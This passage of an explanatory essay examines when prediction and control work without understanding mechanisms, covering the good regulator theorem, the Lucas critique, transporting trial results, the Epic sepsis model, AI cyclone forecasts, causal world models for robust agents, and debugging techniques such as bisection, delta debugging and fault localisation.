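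A controller works only on what it senses. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed near a thermostat warms it by 5 degrees, so the thermostat stays between 20 and 21 degrees while the room drops to about 15. He also mentioned a British National Health Service target that no doctor's appointment list should run longer than four weeks. Practices met it by refusing to book anyone further ahead, and patients waited as long as ever. Doctors in CAST did something similar when they tried drugs on each patient until the extra heartbeats went away. They had good feedback and changed the beats in the right direction, but their patients' survival got worse.

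### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem appears to contradict Kennaway. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have shown that making a model is compulsory for anyone who wants to regulate a system well. They considered a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome,

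H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. If it took the action with the likelier outcome slightly more often, that outcome would become likelier still and the entropy would fall. This is impossible, because the entropy was already as low as possible. So in any given state, all the actions the regulator might take must lead to the same outcome, and it can just as well always take the same one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed action for each state, which mathematicians write as R = h(S).

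That is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model here. A device that heats a cold room, cools a hot one and does nothing in a mild one satisfies the theorem, because its action depends only on the state of the room. It need not represent the walls or predict anything, so it has no model in Kennaway's sense, and there is no real contradiction. Several states can also share an action. If the same action were best in every state, a device that always took it would count as a model of the system. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may be just as successful, but needlessly complicated.

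Their measure of success is also odd. Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, not whether it is desirable, so a regulator that kept the room at freezing point every day would score perfectly. They meant the theorem to apply to the brain, among other things. It is correct, but it gives neuroscientists little reason to expect the brain to contain a detailed picture of the world.

They had a better argument for knowing more about a system, one that doesn't depend on the theorem. A controller that responds only to errors can't act until an error has happened. A cow's body makes more heat when its blood cools, but if cold air blows on the cow, nerves in the skin detect it and the body starts making more heat before the blood has cooled. To build a heating system that does the same, an engineer has to know which disturbances matter and roughly how much heat each one calls for. A thermostat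 can work without this knowledge because a slightly cold room does no harm. Doctors can adjust a patient's blood pressure drugs by trial and error for much the same reason, but they can't choose a drug to prevent sudden death that way, because the first error could kill the patient.

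## Applying a model where conditions have changed

Forecasts and trial results come from particular times and places, and people usually want to use them in others. How much they need to know depends on what has changed. The economist Jacob Marschak showed this in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953) with the example of a firm that pays a tax on every unit it sells.

Suppose a firm pays a tax on each unit it sells. It has tried various levels of output, q, and found that its profit is 14q − q². Profit is highest at an output of 7, where it is 49. While nothing changes, the firm can keep using this formula without knowing why it holds. Then the government raises the tax by 4 per unit. The firm has never sold anything under the new tax, but it knows it will pay an extra 4q, so its profit will be 10q − q². The best output is now 5, which earns 25, while staying at 7 would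 earn only 21. To work this out, the firm still doesn't need to know its costs, its customers' demand or even the old tax rate.

Suppose instead that the tax stays the same and the number of customers doubles. Two different firms could have had the original profit curve. The first has to lower its price to sell more, so it charges 20 − q, and it pays 4 per unit to make its goods and 2 in tax. With twice as many customers it can charge 20 − q/2, so its profit becomes 14q − q²/2 and its best output doubles to 14. The second can sell as much as it likes at a fixed market price of 20, but its production costs are 4q + q² before tax. Extra customers don't change its profit curve, so its best output is still 7. A firm can't tell from its past profits which of these it is, so it has to find out about its demand curve.

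Economists call this lesson Marschak's maxim: an analyst should work out which question needs answering, then learn only as much about the structure as that question requires. The structure also has to stay the same under the change being studied. In *Econometric Causality*, James Heckman (2023) defines structural parameters as those that remain the same under a class of interventions, which need not include every intervention. Even the simple rule of subtracting 4q assumes that the tax doesn't affect demand, which is wrong if rival firms pay it too and raise their prices.

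### When people react to the policy

Sometimes the structure changes because people respond to the policy. In the 1960s many economists thought governments could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, since the two had tended to move in opposite directions. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned that this would stop working once people came to expect the inflation.

Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent minus half the difference between actual and expected inflation, because firms hire more when prices rise faster than expected. As long as people expect 2 per cent inflation, recorded unemployment will equal 6 per cent minus half of inflation. A government that relies on this pattern might aim for 6 per cent inflation to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. This works until people start to expect 6 per cent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, while inflation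 stays at 6 per cent.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas raised a general objection to the large economic models of the time. People decide how much to save, charge or hire partly by what they expect the government to do. Equations fitted under one policy therefore describe how people behave under that policy, and may not hold under another. Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short run, but argued that this success gave no reason to trust them for comparing policies. Many economists took the simultaneous rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s as confirmation, though others blamed mainly the price of oil.

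Lucas wanted economists to model people's tastes and the available technology because he expected these to stay the same when policy changed. Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no parameters that are truly unaffected by policy. He could be right, but economists seldom need parameters that stay the same under every policy. A model of saving that holds up under moderate tax changes is useful to a finance minister considering one, even if it would fail after a revolution.

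### Moving the result of a trial

A drug doesn't change its chemistry when it reaches a new town, but its average effect may still differ there because the patients do. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have studied when researchers can carry an effect from one population to another. In the simplest case, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z a characteristic of the patients, such as age. P stands for probabilities in the trial and P* for probabilities in the new population. The formula weights the trial result for each kind of patient by how common such patients are in the new population.

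Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 2 percentage points in young patients and 10 in old patients. In a trial where 80 per cent of patients are young, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. In a town where only 30 per cent are young, the average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points. Doctors in the town can calculate this from the trial and a count of their patients' ages, without running a new trial.

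The calculation is correct only if young and old patients in the town respond like patients of the same age group in the trial. So z has to include everything that both changes the drug's effect and differs between the two places. The trial must also have included every kind of patient found in the town, and the drug must not change z.

Knowing the mechanism helps mainly in choosing z. Two towns differ in many ways, and if a drug has been tried in only one of them, their records can't show which differences change its effect. A pharmacologist who knows that the kidneys clear the drug would compare how common kidney disease is in each town.

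A forecaster can also adjust for too much. Suppose the trial recorded grey hair instead of age, and all the old patients but none of the young ones had it. Another town has the same 80 per cent of young people as the trial, but half of its old people dye their hair, so only 10 per cent of its people are grey. Weighting by hair gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points, when the right answer is still 3.6. The error comes from treating hair as if it influenced the response to the drug, even though the figures for hair are accurate. Avoiding it takes some idea of what does influence the response.

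That idea can be rough, and it can come from repeated trials rather than biology. If researchers run the same trial in twenty very different towns and find the same effects within each age group, doctors in the next town have good reason to expect the same effects there.

### The Epic sepsis model

Prediction models also sometimes work poorly in places other than where they were developed. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

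*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. In 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 per cent). It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, only about one in eight of whom had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

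The change of hospital was only part of the problem. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes Epic's definition as based on the treatment and care patients received. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well partly by reflecting what doctors have noticed. Successful treatment can also lower the AUC, but it is unlikely to account for most of so large a gap.

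Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. All four systems had retrained it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from the new design. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, although more than 100 organisations still used the original.

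The new version needs different alert thresholds at different hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it intended. Even with each site's own threshold, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

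Comparing AUCs between hospitals is also less informative because an AUC depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing anyone the scores. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. A hospital with many such patients will report a higher AUC even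 if the model is no better at the difficult cases.

This history is fairly encouraging for people who want to predict without understanding mechanisms. The remedies included clearer definitions and local data, but not a better explanation of how sepsis develops. Dutta and colleagues also checked performance every week for more than five months and found no decline. Hospitals can check this often because they see many cases of sepsis.

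### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The most powerful cyclones are rare, and climate change may bring some stronger than any on record. Learned weather models do well on ordinary days, but that doesn't show whether they can forecast such a storm. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model called FourCastNet with strong storms removed from its training data.

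Meteorologists rate cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. From the 1979–2015 training data, Sun and colleagues removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly Categories 3 to 5. This took out a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version of the model with a quarter removed at random but all the strong storms left in. They tested these two versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

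The control version did about as well as the one trained on everything. The version trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a storm was already stronger than any in its training data at the start of a forecast, this version wrongly predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts showed a much weaker storm than the real one. Yet it was about as accurate as the other versions for global weather overall, so the usual scores alone would not have revealed the problem. It also forecast the storms' tracks about as well as the others did, since a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

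Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model without strong storms from only one ocean. A version trained without those from the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 there it did about as well as the full model. It had apparently learned something useful from strong storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, though they remained in all the training data. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour. Whether conditions count as new therefore depends on more than the place or the numbers. Deciding which past storms are relevant to a future one is the same problem as choosing z for a drug, and it also takes some knowledge of the mechanism.

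The obvious explanation for the failure is that FourCastNet hadn't learned the physics. Sun and colleagues tested one piece of it. Above the surface layer, the wind and pressure in a cyclone roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the speed of the wind circling the centre, r the distance from the centre, Z the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance. But the version trained on all the storms violated it too, about as much, and still forecast them far better. So a model can forecast storms like the ones it has seen without obeying this law, and forcing it to obey might not help with stronger ones. Sun and colleagues think it would be more promising to have physics-based models generate very strong storms and add those to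 the training data.

They ran this test on one fairly old model, chosen partly because training it 25 times took little compute. Newer models forecast real storms much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the European Centre's physics-based forecasts. One learned model, FGN, forecast location better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms scored from 2025. It still underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based forecasts were closer. Nobody had removed strong storms from FGN's training data, so its success doesn't show that it could forecast a storm of unprecedented strength. Learned models can also do badly on unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but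 did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

A physics-based model has an advantage in forecasting an unprecedented storm because the equations of motion hold at any wind speed. But its adjustable approximations for clouds and for the exchange of heat with the sea may not hold in such a storm, so there is good but not conclusive reason to trust its forecast.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

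In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) tried to prove that an agent cannot adapt to new conditions without causal knowledge. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and its regret, δ, is how much worse it does than the best possible choice. A shift is an intervention on the environment, such as setting the air pressure low or doing so with some probability. The agent is told what has changed and has to decide without any practice in the new conditions.

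They prove that if the agent's regret stays below δ for all such shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its payoff. The model includes which variables affect which and with what probabilities. Its errors shrink in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact when regret is zero. Conversely, a good enough causal model is enough to choose well after any of these shifts.

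In the barometer example, an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of a storm is above 0.2. The agent should take one if low pressure has moved the needle, because the chance is then 0.7, but not if someone has pushed the needle down, because the chance is then 0.18. An agent that had learned only that low readings go with storms would take the umbrella in both cases.

An observer can recover the 0.18 from the agent's choices. Suppose somebody with power over the weather pushes the needle down, then brings on a storm with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If s is the ordinary chance of a storm, the total chance is p + (1 − p)s. The observer raises p gradually and sees the agent start taking the umbrella at p = 0.024. The total must be 0.2 at that point, so s = (0.2 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) = 0.18. The proof uses many such switching points to work out the rest of the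 model.

Richens and Everitt apply this to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep judging risks well from symptoms, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. For example, if a drug has lowered everyone's temperature, a normal temperature no longer suggests that a patient is free of infection. Records of fever and infection from the old ward can't establish this by themselves, because they would look the same if fever caused the infection, and in that case the drug would have cured the infection.

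The proof covers only decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, that don't affect the things the payoff depends on. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents that act on their environment and shows that an agent concerned only with the next step can choose perfectly without having learned how its actions change the environment.

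Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", and by "understanding" they mean having learned a causal model. This is a much weaker kind of understanding than a meteorologist's. The agent with the umbrella has to know that lowering the pressure brings storms 70 per cent of the time, but it doesn't have to know that rising air cools and its moisture condenses. It would need to know that only if the shifts included interventions on the rising air or the moisture. The more of a system's parts the shifts change directly, the more of the mechanism an agent has to have learned to cope with them. The causal model is reconstructed from the agent's decisions, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could find the model by looking inside the agent.

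Few agents face anything close to the full range of possible shifts, and many get to practise. The theorem assumes that the agent gets no feedback after the shift, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which keeps measuring the temperature.

### Understanding as an investment

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares learning how a system works to a capital investment, because it takes a lot of work at the start and then helps every time conditions change. His simplest example is a maze. Somebody who has to cross it once should try different paths, but somebody who will cross it many times, between different points, could look for a long unbroken line of walls with a single gap. Every route from one side of that line to the other goes through the gap, so knowing about it helps on all later trips.

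He makes the same point with manioc, a root that can contain enough cyanide to poison people. Over generations, communities that eat it developed ways to make it safe without knowing about the cyanide. But a cook who wanted to skip a step had no safe way to find out whether it mattered. Now that chemists know about the cyanide, they can test a new recipe before anyone eats it.

Suppose it costs F to learn the mechanism and c to adapt to each change after that. Without knowing the mechanism, it costs r to retest or retrain after each change. Learning the mechanism is cheaper overall after more than F / (r − c) changes. If F is 100, r is 7 and c is 2, the two approaches cost the same after 20 changes. A company with six months of money left would be foolish to learn the mechanism if it had to wait for that many changes to recover the cost.

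Wentworth thinks people usually invest too little in understanding. One reply is that r is often small. The Massachusetts hospitals trained their sepsis model on five months of records they already had, and finding out how sepsis develops would have cost far more. Another reply is that methods such as trials and neural networks work in almost any field, whereas knowledge of a mechanism is useful only for systems that share it. Wentworth agrees that the methods apply widely but answers that each model they produce has to be rebuilt when conditions change. He also describes the returns on understanding as permanent, which is too optimistic. A mechanic who mastered carburettors lost much of the benefit when carmakers switched to fuel injection.

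Monitoring can also replace understanding if errors show up quickly and do little harm. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. By a standard calculation, about 85 cases give a four in five chance of detecting the fall. The Michigan hospital had about eight sepsis cases a day, so it would see that many in less than a fortnight. There were 20 Category 5 cyclones in six years, and at that rate forecasters would need about 25 years. They would notice a failure as complete as FourCastNet's after the first storm or two, but by then people would have relied on the forecast. It is safer to run a physics-based model alongside the learned one and treat a large disagreement about a storm's strength as a warning.

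## Finding what triggers a software failure

Unlike doctors and ecologists, programmers can look up how their system works, because a program's source code sets out every step. But a web browser has millions of lines of code, and reading enough of them to explain one crash can take days, so programmers often experiment first. They distinguish a failure, which is observable wrong behaviour, from a fault, which is the flaw in the code that causes it. By experimenting, they can often stop a failure or find what triggers it without finding the fault.

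### Restarting and rolling back

The simplest thing to try is restarting the program. This helps when the problem developed while the program was running, as when two tasks are each waiting for the other to finish. A restart returns the program to its starting state, which its developers have often tested most thoroughly.

In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) tested which software failures a restart can fix. They adapted an auction website modelled on eBay to run as small components, such as one for placing bids and one for browsing categories. They kept all important data outside the components, so restarting one lost very little. They then introduced 26 kinds of fault, including endless loops and corrupted data. Restarting one or more components got the site working again in 17 cases, though in four of these someone also had to correct the database by hand. Two more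 faults cleared up by themselves, and five required restarting the whole server process or the operating system. These figures don't show what share of real failures a restart would fix, because the researchers chose the faults on the advice of people in the industry and had built the site to be easy to restart.

Most components restarted in about half a second, compared with 19 seconds for the whole process. In a test with 500 simulated customers and three faults, 233 requests failed when the researchers restarted only components, and 11,752 failed when they restarted the process.

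The site needed very little diagnosis. A recovery program counted how often each component had taken part in a failed request and restarted the one most likely to be at fault. If that didn't help, it restarted larger and larger parts of the site, and finally called a human. A wrong guess did little harm. Restarting a component caused 78 requests to fail on average, while 102 requests failed during one second of waiting for a diagnosis.

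A failure returns after a restart if the fault is still there and the same conditions recur. Candea and colleagues made one component of a website waste 250 kilobytes of memory every time a customer used it. The site ran low on memory after about seven minutes and again about six minutes later. Restarting the component each time kept the site running for the whole half-hour test. The recovery program chose what to restart first from its record of how much memory each restart had freed. Nobody had to find the faulty line of code, but with twice as many customers the memory would have run out twice as fast.

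If the failure began with a new version of the program, engineers can roll back, or return to the old version. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to get the service working as well as they can before looking for the cause, and to save the logs for later. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, lists other measures that don't require a full understanding of the outage, such as adding capacity or moving traffic elsewhere. But engineers still have to know roughly what kind of failure it is. If a new release is causing errors in one place, moving the traffic helps only until the next place gets the release, perhaps half an hour later.

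A recurring failure can be confusing, as in an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a database query produced a new configuration file every five minutes, which went out to the whole network. That morning, engineers had begun changing the database's permissions. On the parts they had changed, the query returned duplicate rows, which made the file too big for the software that read it, and the software crashed. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. About three hours after the trouble began, they stopped producing new files, restored an old one and restarted the software. Restarting alone would have worked only until the next bad file arrived. The engineers had to know that the file was causing the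 crashes, but they could have restored the old one without knowing why the new one had grown.

Crume, Cepoi and colleagues warn in *Incident Management Guide* that outages tend to come back if nobody follows them up, so Google's engineers start writing an account of each one as soon as they have resolved it. In practice, Google's own teams are often less orderly than this advice, according to acmqueue (2020).

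### Bisection

A successful rollback also narrows the search, because something that changed between the two versions must have triggered the failure. Suppose last month's version works, today's fails, and programmers made 1,000 changes in between. They can test the version halfway between the two. If it fails, the trigger is among the first 500 changes; otherwise, it is among the last 500. Each test halves the number of candidates, so about ten tests leave only one, and nobody has to read any of the changes before then. This method is called bisection. Google engineers also use it on large systems, by checking the data that passes between one half of the components and the other.

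Bisection assumes that every intermediate version will run, that the failure stays once it has appeared, and that a test always gives the same result. The last assumption is often wrong for failures that depend on timing. If a bad version fails in only half of its runs, a single run will miss the failure half the time, and the search will continue in the wrong half of the remaining versions. Running each version seven times, and accepting it as good only if it works every time, cuts the chance of this mistake to (1/2)⁷, or less than 1 per cent, for each bad version tested. A search that tests ten versions then takes up to 70 runs.

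### Delta debugging

Sometimes several things have to be present together for a program to fail. Suppose a program fails on an input of eight lines, but only if lines 2 and 7 are both there. Lines 1 to 4 work by themselves and so do lines 5 to 8, so simple halving gets stuck. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe a method called delta debugging that gets past this:

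1. Divide the input into n parts, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part by itself. If one of them fails, throw the rest away and go back to the beginning with n = 2.
3. If none fails, test what is left when each part is removed in turn. If that fails, throw the removed part away, lower n by one (but not below 2) and start again.
4. If nothing has failed, double n, up to the number of lines left. Stop when the parts are already single lines.

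On the eight lines, and skipping any combination that has already had its test, the method goes as follows:

| Lines left | Parts | New tests that work | New test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | 1234, 5678 | none |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 12, 34, 56, 78, 345678 | 125678 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | none | 1278 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 | none | none |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 278 |
| 2, 7, 8 | 3 | 28 | 27 |
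| 2, 7 | 2 | none | none, so stop |

The search first makes progress when it splits the input into four parts. No quarter causes the failure by itself, but the failure still occurs without lines 3 and 4, so the search removes them. It then removes lines 5 and 6, then line 1, then line 8. The whole search takes 16 tests, although the eight lines have 256 possible subsets.

Deleting one line at a time would have taken only eight tests here. Delta debugging is worthwhile for long inputs that are mostly irrelevant to the failure, because it can remove large pieces at once. Cleve and Zeller used it on an early version of the Mozilla web browser, which crashed when somebody printed a certain page. In 57 tests it reduced the page from 896 lines to one. That line created a list from which readers could choose several items. In another 39 tests it reduced the user's 95 actions to three. The computer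 did this without any information about how the browser worked.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining piece prevents the failure. A smaller failing input may still exist. Suppose one line opens a bracket and another closes it, and neither is related to the failure. If the program rejects any input with an unmatched bracket, removing only one of the lines prevents the failure, so both may stay.

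Combinations that won't run can also slow the search. In the worst case, n pieces take n² + 3n tests. Cleve and Zeller looked for the cause of a failure in a 178,000-line change to GDB, a program used to debug other programs. They split it into 8,721 small changes, but almost no combination of these produced a program that would run. The search found the change responsible after 470 tests of about three minutes each, or roughly a day. Keeping changes to the same function together reduced this to 97 tests, which took about four hours. They had to know how programs are organised to group the changes, but they didn't need any idea of what was wrong with this one.

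### Causes and faults

Delta debugging relies on Cleve and Zeller's definition of a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Proving that something caused a failure therefore means removing it and running the program again. By this definition, the electricity supply is a cause of every crash. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, therefore looks for the smallest difference between the run that failed and the most similar run that doesn't fail. This excludes the electricity supply, because a world without it would differ too much from the one in which the program failed.

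A programmer can usually run a program twice from the same starting point and change one thing. This is a great advantage over doctors, who can never see how the same patient would have fared both with and without a drug. Zeller writes that debugging is the only scientific discipline that can claim to deal with actual causality, but this is an exaggeration, since chemists can repeat their experiments too.

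The programmer's finding may be true only of that run. In one of Cleve and Zeller's examples, a program multiplies the whole numbers from 0 to 5, starting with a product of 1. Delta debugging correctly shows that setting the product to 1 made no difference to the result, because multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the starting value. But if the programmer deleted that step, the program would give wrong answers when multiplying the numbers from 1 to 5.

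The trigger that delta debugging finds also does not have to be a fault. The line that crashed Mozilla was legitimate, since web pages may contain such lists, and so was the change of permissions at Cloudflare. The faults at Cloudflare were in a query that worked correctly only when one set of tables was visible to it, and in software that crashed when a file was too long.

Zeller describes how a fault leads to a failure in four steps. A programmer puts a fault in the code, some input causes the program to run the faulty code, this corrupts the program's state (the values it is storing at that moment), and the corruption spreads until somebody can see it. Suppose a cinema charges 10 for a ticket and takes 2 off for members, but a programmer has typed 20 instead of 2:

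| Line | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | discount = 20 |
| 2 | price = 10 |
| 3 | if the customer is a member: |
| 4 | price = price − discount |
| 5 | show price |

The stored discount is wrong from line 1 onwards, whoever is buying. For a member, line 4 passes the error on to the price, and line 5 shows a ticket costing −10. Other customers see the right price because their price doesn't use the discount. Passing a test therefore doesn't prove that a program has no faults, even in the code that the test ran. If a programmer compared a member's purchase with a non-member's, delta debugging would correctly report membership as the trigger, but the fault is in the discount stored at line 1.

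To find the fault, the programmer has to work back from the failure to the first point where the state is wrong. This can take a long search in a real program. Zeller counted 42,991 variables in the state of a widely used compiler at a single moment. Delta debugging can help here too, by comparing the states of a working run and a failing run and narrowing down which differences cause the failure. But somebody still has to judge which values are wrong. Experiments on the cinema's program can show that the price stays positive as long as the discount is below 10, but they can't show that the cinema meant the discount to be 2. That information has to come from a specification or from a person who knows what the program is for.

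### Ranking lines by correlation

Another approach is to use the tests that programmers have already run. Statistical fault localisation records which lines each test runs, and gives a high score to lines that failing tests run and passing tests mostly don't. One popular score is the Ochiai coefficient, which takes its name from a Japanese zoologist who used it to compare the fish of different regions:

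score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the line, n_f the number of failing tests that don't, and e_p the number of passing tests that run it. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the line and no passing test does.

Suppose the cinema's programmer tests two members, who get the wrong price, and four other customers, who get the right one. All six tests run lines 1, 2, 3 and 5, so each of these lines scores 2 / √(2 × 6) = 0.58. Only the two failing tests run line 4, so it scores 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1. Line 4 therefore ranks first, while the faulty line 1 ties with three correct lines. Testing more customers who aren't members would lower the faulty line's score further, and six more would bring it down to 2 / √(2 × 12) = 0.41.

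The scores measure only correlation. If line 1 had been correct and the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of a minus in line 4, the same tests would have failed and each line's score would have been unchanged, but the ranking would have been right. A programmer has to know what the discount should be to tell the two cases apart. Zeller uses the term "anomalies" for the patterns that such methods find, and says that they are good places to start looking but are not causes until an experiment has confirmed them.

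In *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, Rößler (2012) doubts that a fault has one correct location, because programmers can often fix it equally well in several places. Dividing the discount by ten in line 4 would give members the right price. But if another part of the program printed the discount on membership cards, the cards would still show 20, so programmers can have good reason to prefer one place to another.

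### Programmers with a ranked list

For years, researchers mostly judged these methods by how much of a program a programmer could skip before reaching the faulty line. This assumes that people work down the list in order and recognise the fault when they reach it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested the assumption on graduate students at Georgia Tech, some of whom had worked in industry. The students had 30 minutes for each of two debugging tasks. In a version of Tetris with about 2,400 lines of code, square blocks rose when the player rotated them. In NanoXML, a program of about 4,400 lines that reads structured text files, a valid file produced an error message.

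In the main experiment, 24 students did one task with ordinary debugging tools and the other with a list of lines ranked by an older formula, Tarantula. The list made no significant difference to the average time on either task. Among the ten students who finished both tasks, those with the list took just under 9 minutes on average to solve the Tetris task, compared with about 14 and a half without it. This difference was statistically significant, but Parnin and Orso chose these students after seeing their results, so it is fairly weak evidence that the list helps skilled programmers.

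They then gave the list to ten more students for both tasks and changed the ranking for some of them. In Tetris they moved the faulty line from 7th place down to 35th, and in NanoXML from 83rd up to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML ranking were even slightly slower. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but a plausible reason the ranking mattered so little is that people used the list to find a place to start. Four of the students with the worse Tetris ranking got to the fault through another line in the same function, which was third on their list.

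Of ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the list there. The others went on for another ten minutes on average. The Tetris fault was much like the cinema's. Somebody had given the square block the wrong number of possible orientations, which doesn't look wrong to a reader who doesn't know what the number is for. Many students asked for the runtime values of variables, or for an explanation of why a line was on the list.

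Some students, all working without the list, stopped the square from rising by changing the code that rotates blocks, and left the wrong number uncorrected. Parnin and Orso suggest that such a list may help programmers correct the fault instead of just the failure, though they call this a preliminary observation.

A rough idea of the mechanism would have made the ranking much more useful. The NanoXML failure involved a missing prefix before a colon, and searching the list for "prefix" or "colon" would have put the faulty line among the first five results. Parnin and Orso also describe an earlier study of Whyline, a tool that lets programmers click on something on the screen, ask why it looks as it does, and trace it back through the code. Twenty people looked for two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines, and those with Whyline finished about twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.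 That study is hard to compare with the one on Tetris and NanoXML, but both suggest that programmers benefit most from seeing how a failure came about.

*Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2023) found that 55 per cent of the experiments it reviewed from 2017 to 2022 still made at least one of three convenient assumptions: that finding the first faulty line is enough, that a fault is in only one place, and that the place where somebody fixed the program is where the fault was. One program in the study wrongly gave students an A if their mark was exactly on the boundary between two grades, because it used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" in three separate lines. Under the second assumption, a method that finds one of these lines would count as successful, but a programmer who corrected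 only that line would leave the other boundaries wrong. On 352 faults, the assumptions made methods for locating faults look about 13 per cent more effective on average.

Soremekun and colleagues also showed pairs of diagnoses to 76 people, 58 per cent of whom were professional developers or testers and most of the rest students. In each pair, one diagnosis relied on an assumption and the other did not. When a fault was in several places, 83 per cent preferred to see all of them. When several neighbouring lines were faulty, 62 per cent preferred the full set to a single line. On the remaining assumption, 41 people preferred to see the root cause of a fault and 35 the place where somebody had fixed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study didn't measure whether the preferred diagnoses led to faster or better repairs.

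## Repairing a program: passing the tests and removing the fault

Programmers usually check a repair by running the tests again. Researchers call a change that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the cinema's programmer has two tests, one checking that an adult member pays 8 and the other that an adult non-member pays 10. All three changes in this table pass both tests. The last two columns show what happens when the cinema later starts selling child tickets at 6 and printing the discount on membership cards.

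| Change | Adult member pays | Child member pays | Discount on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1: discount = 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
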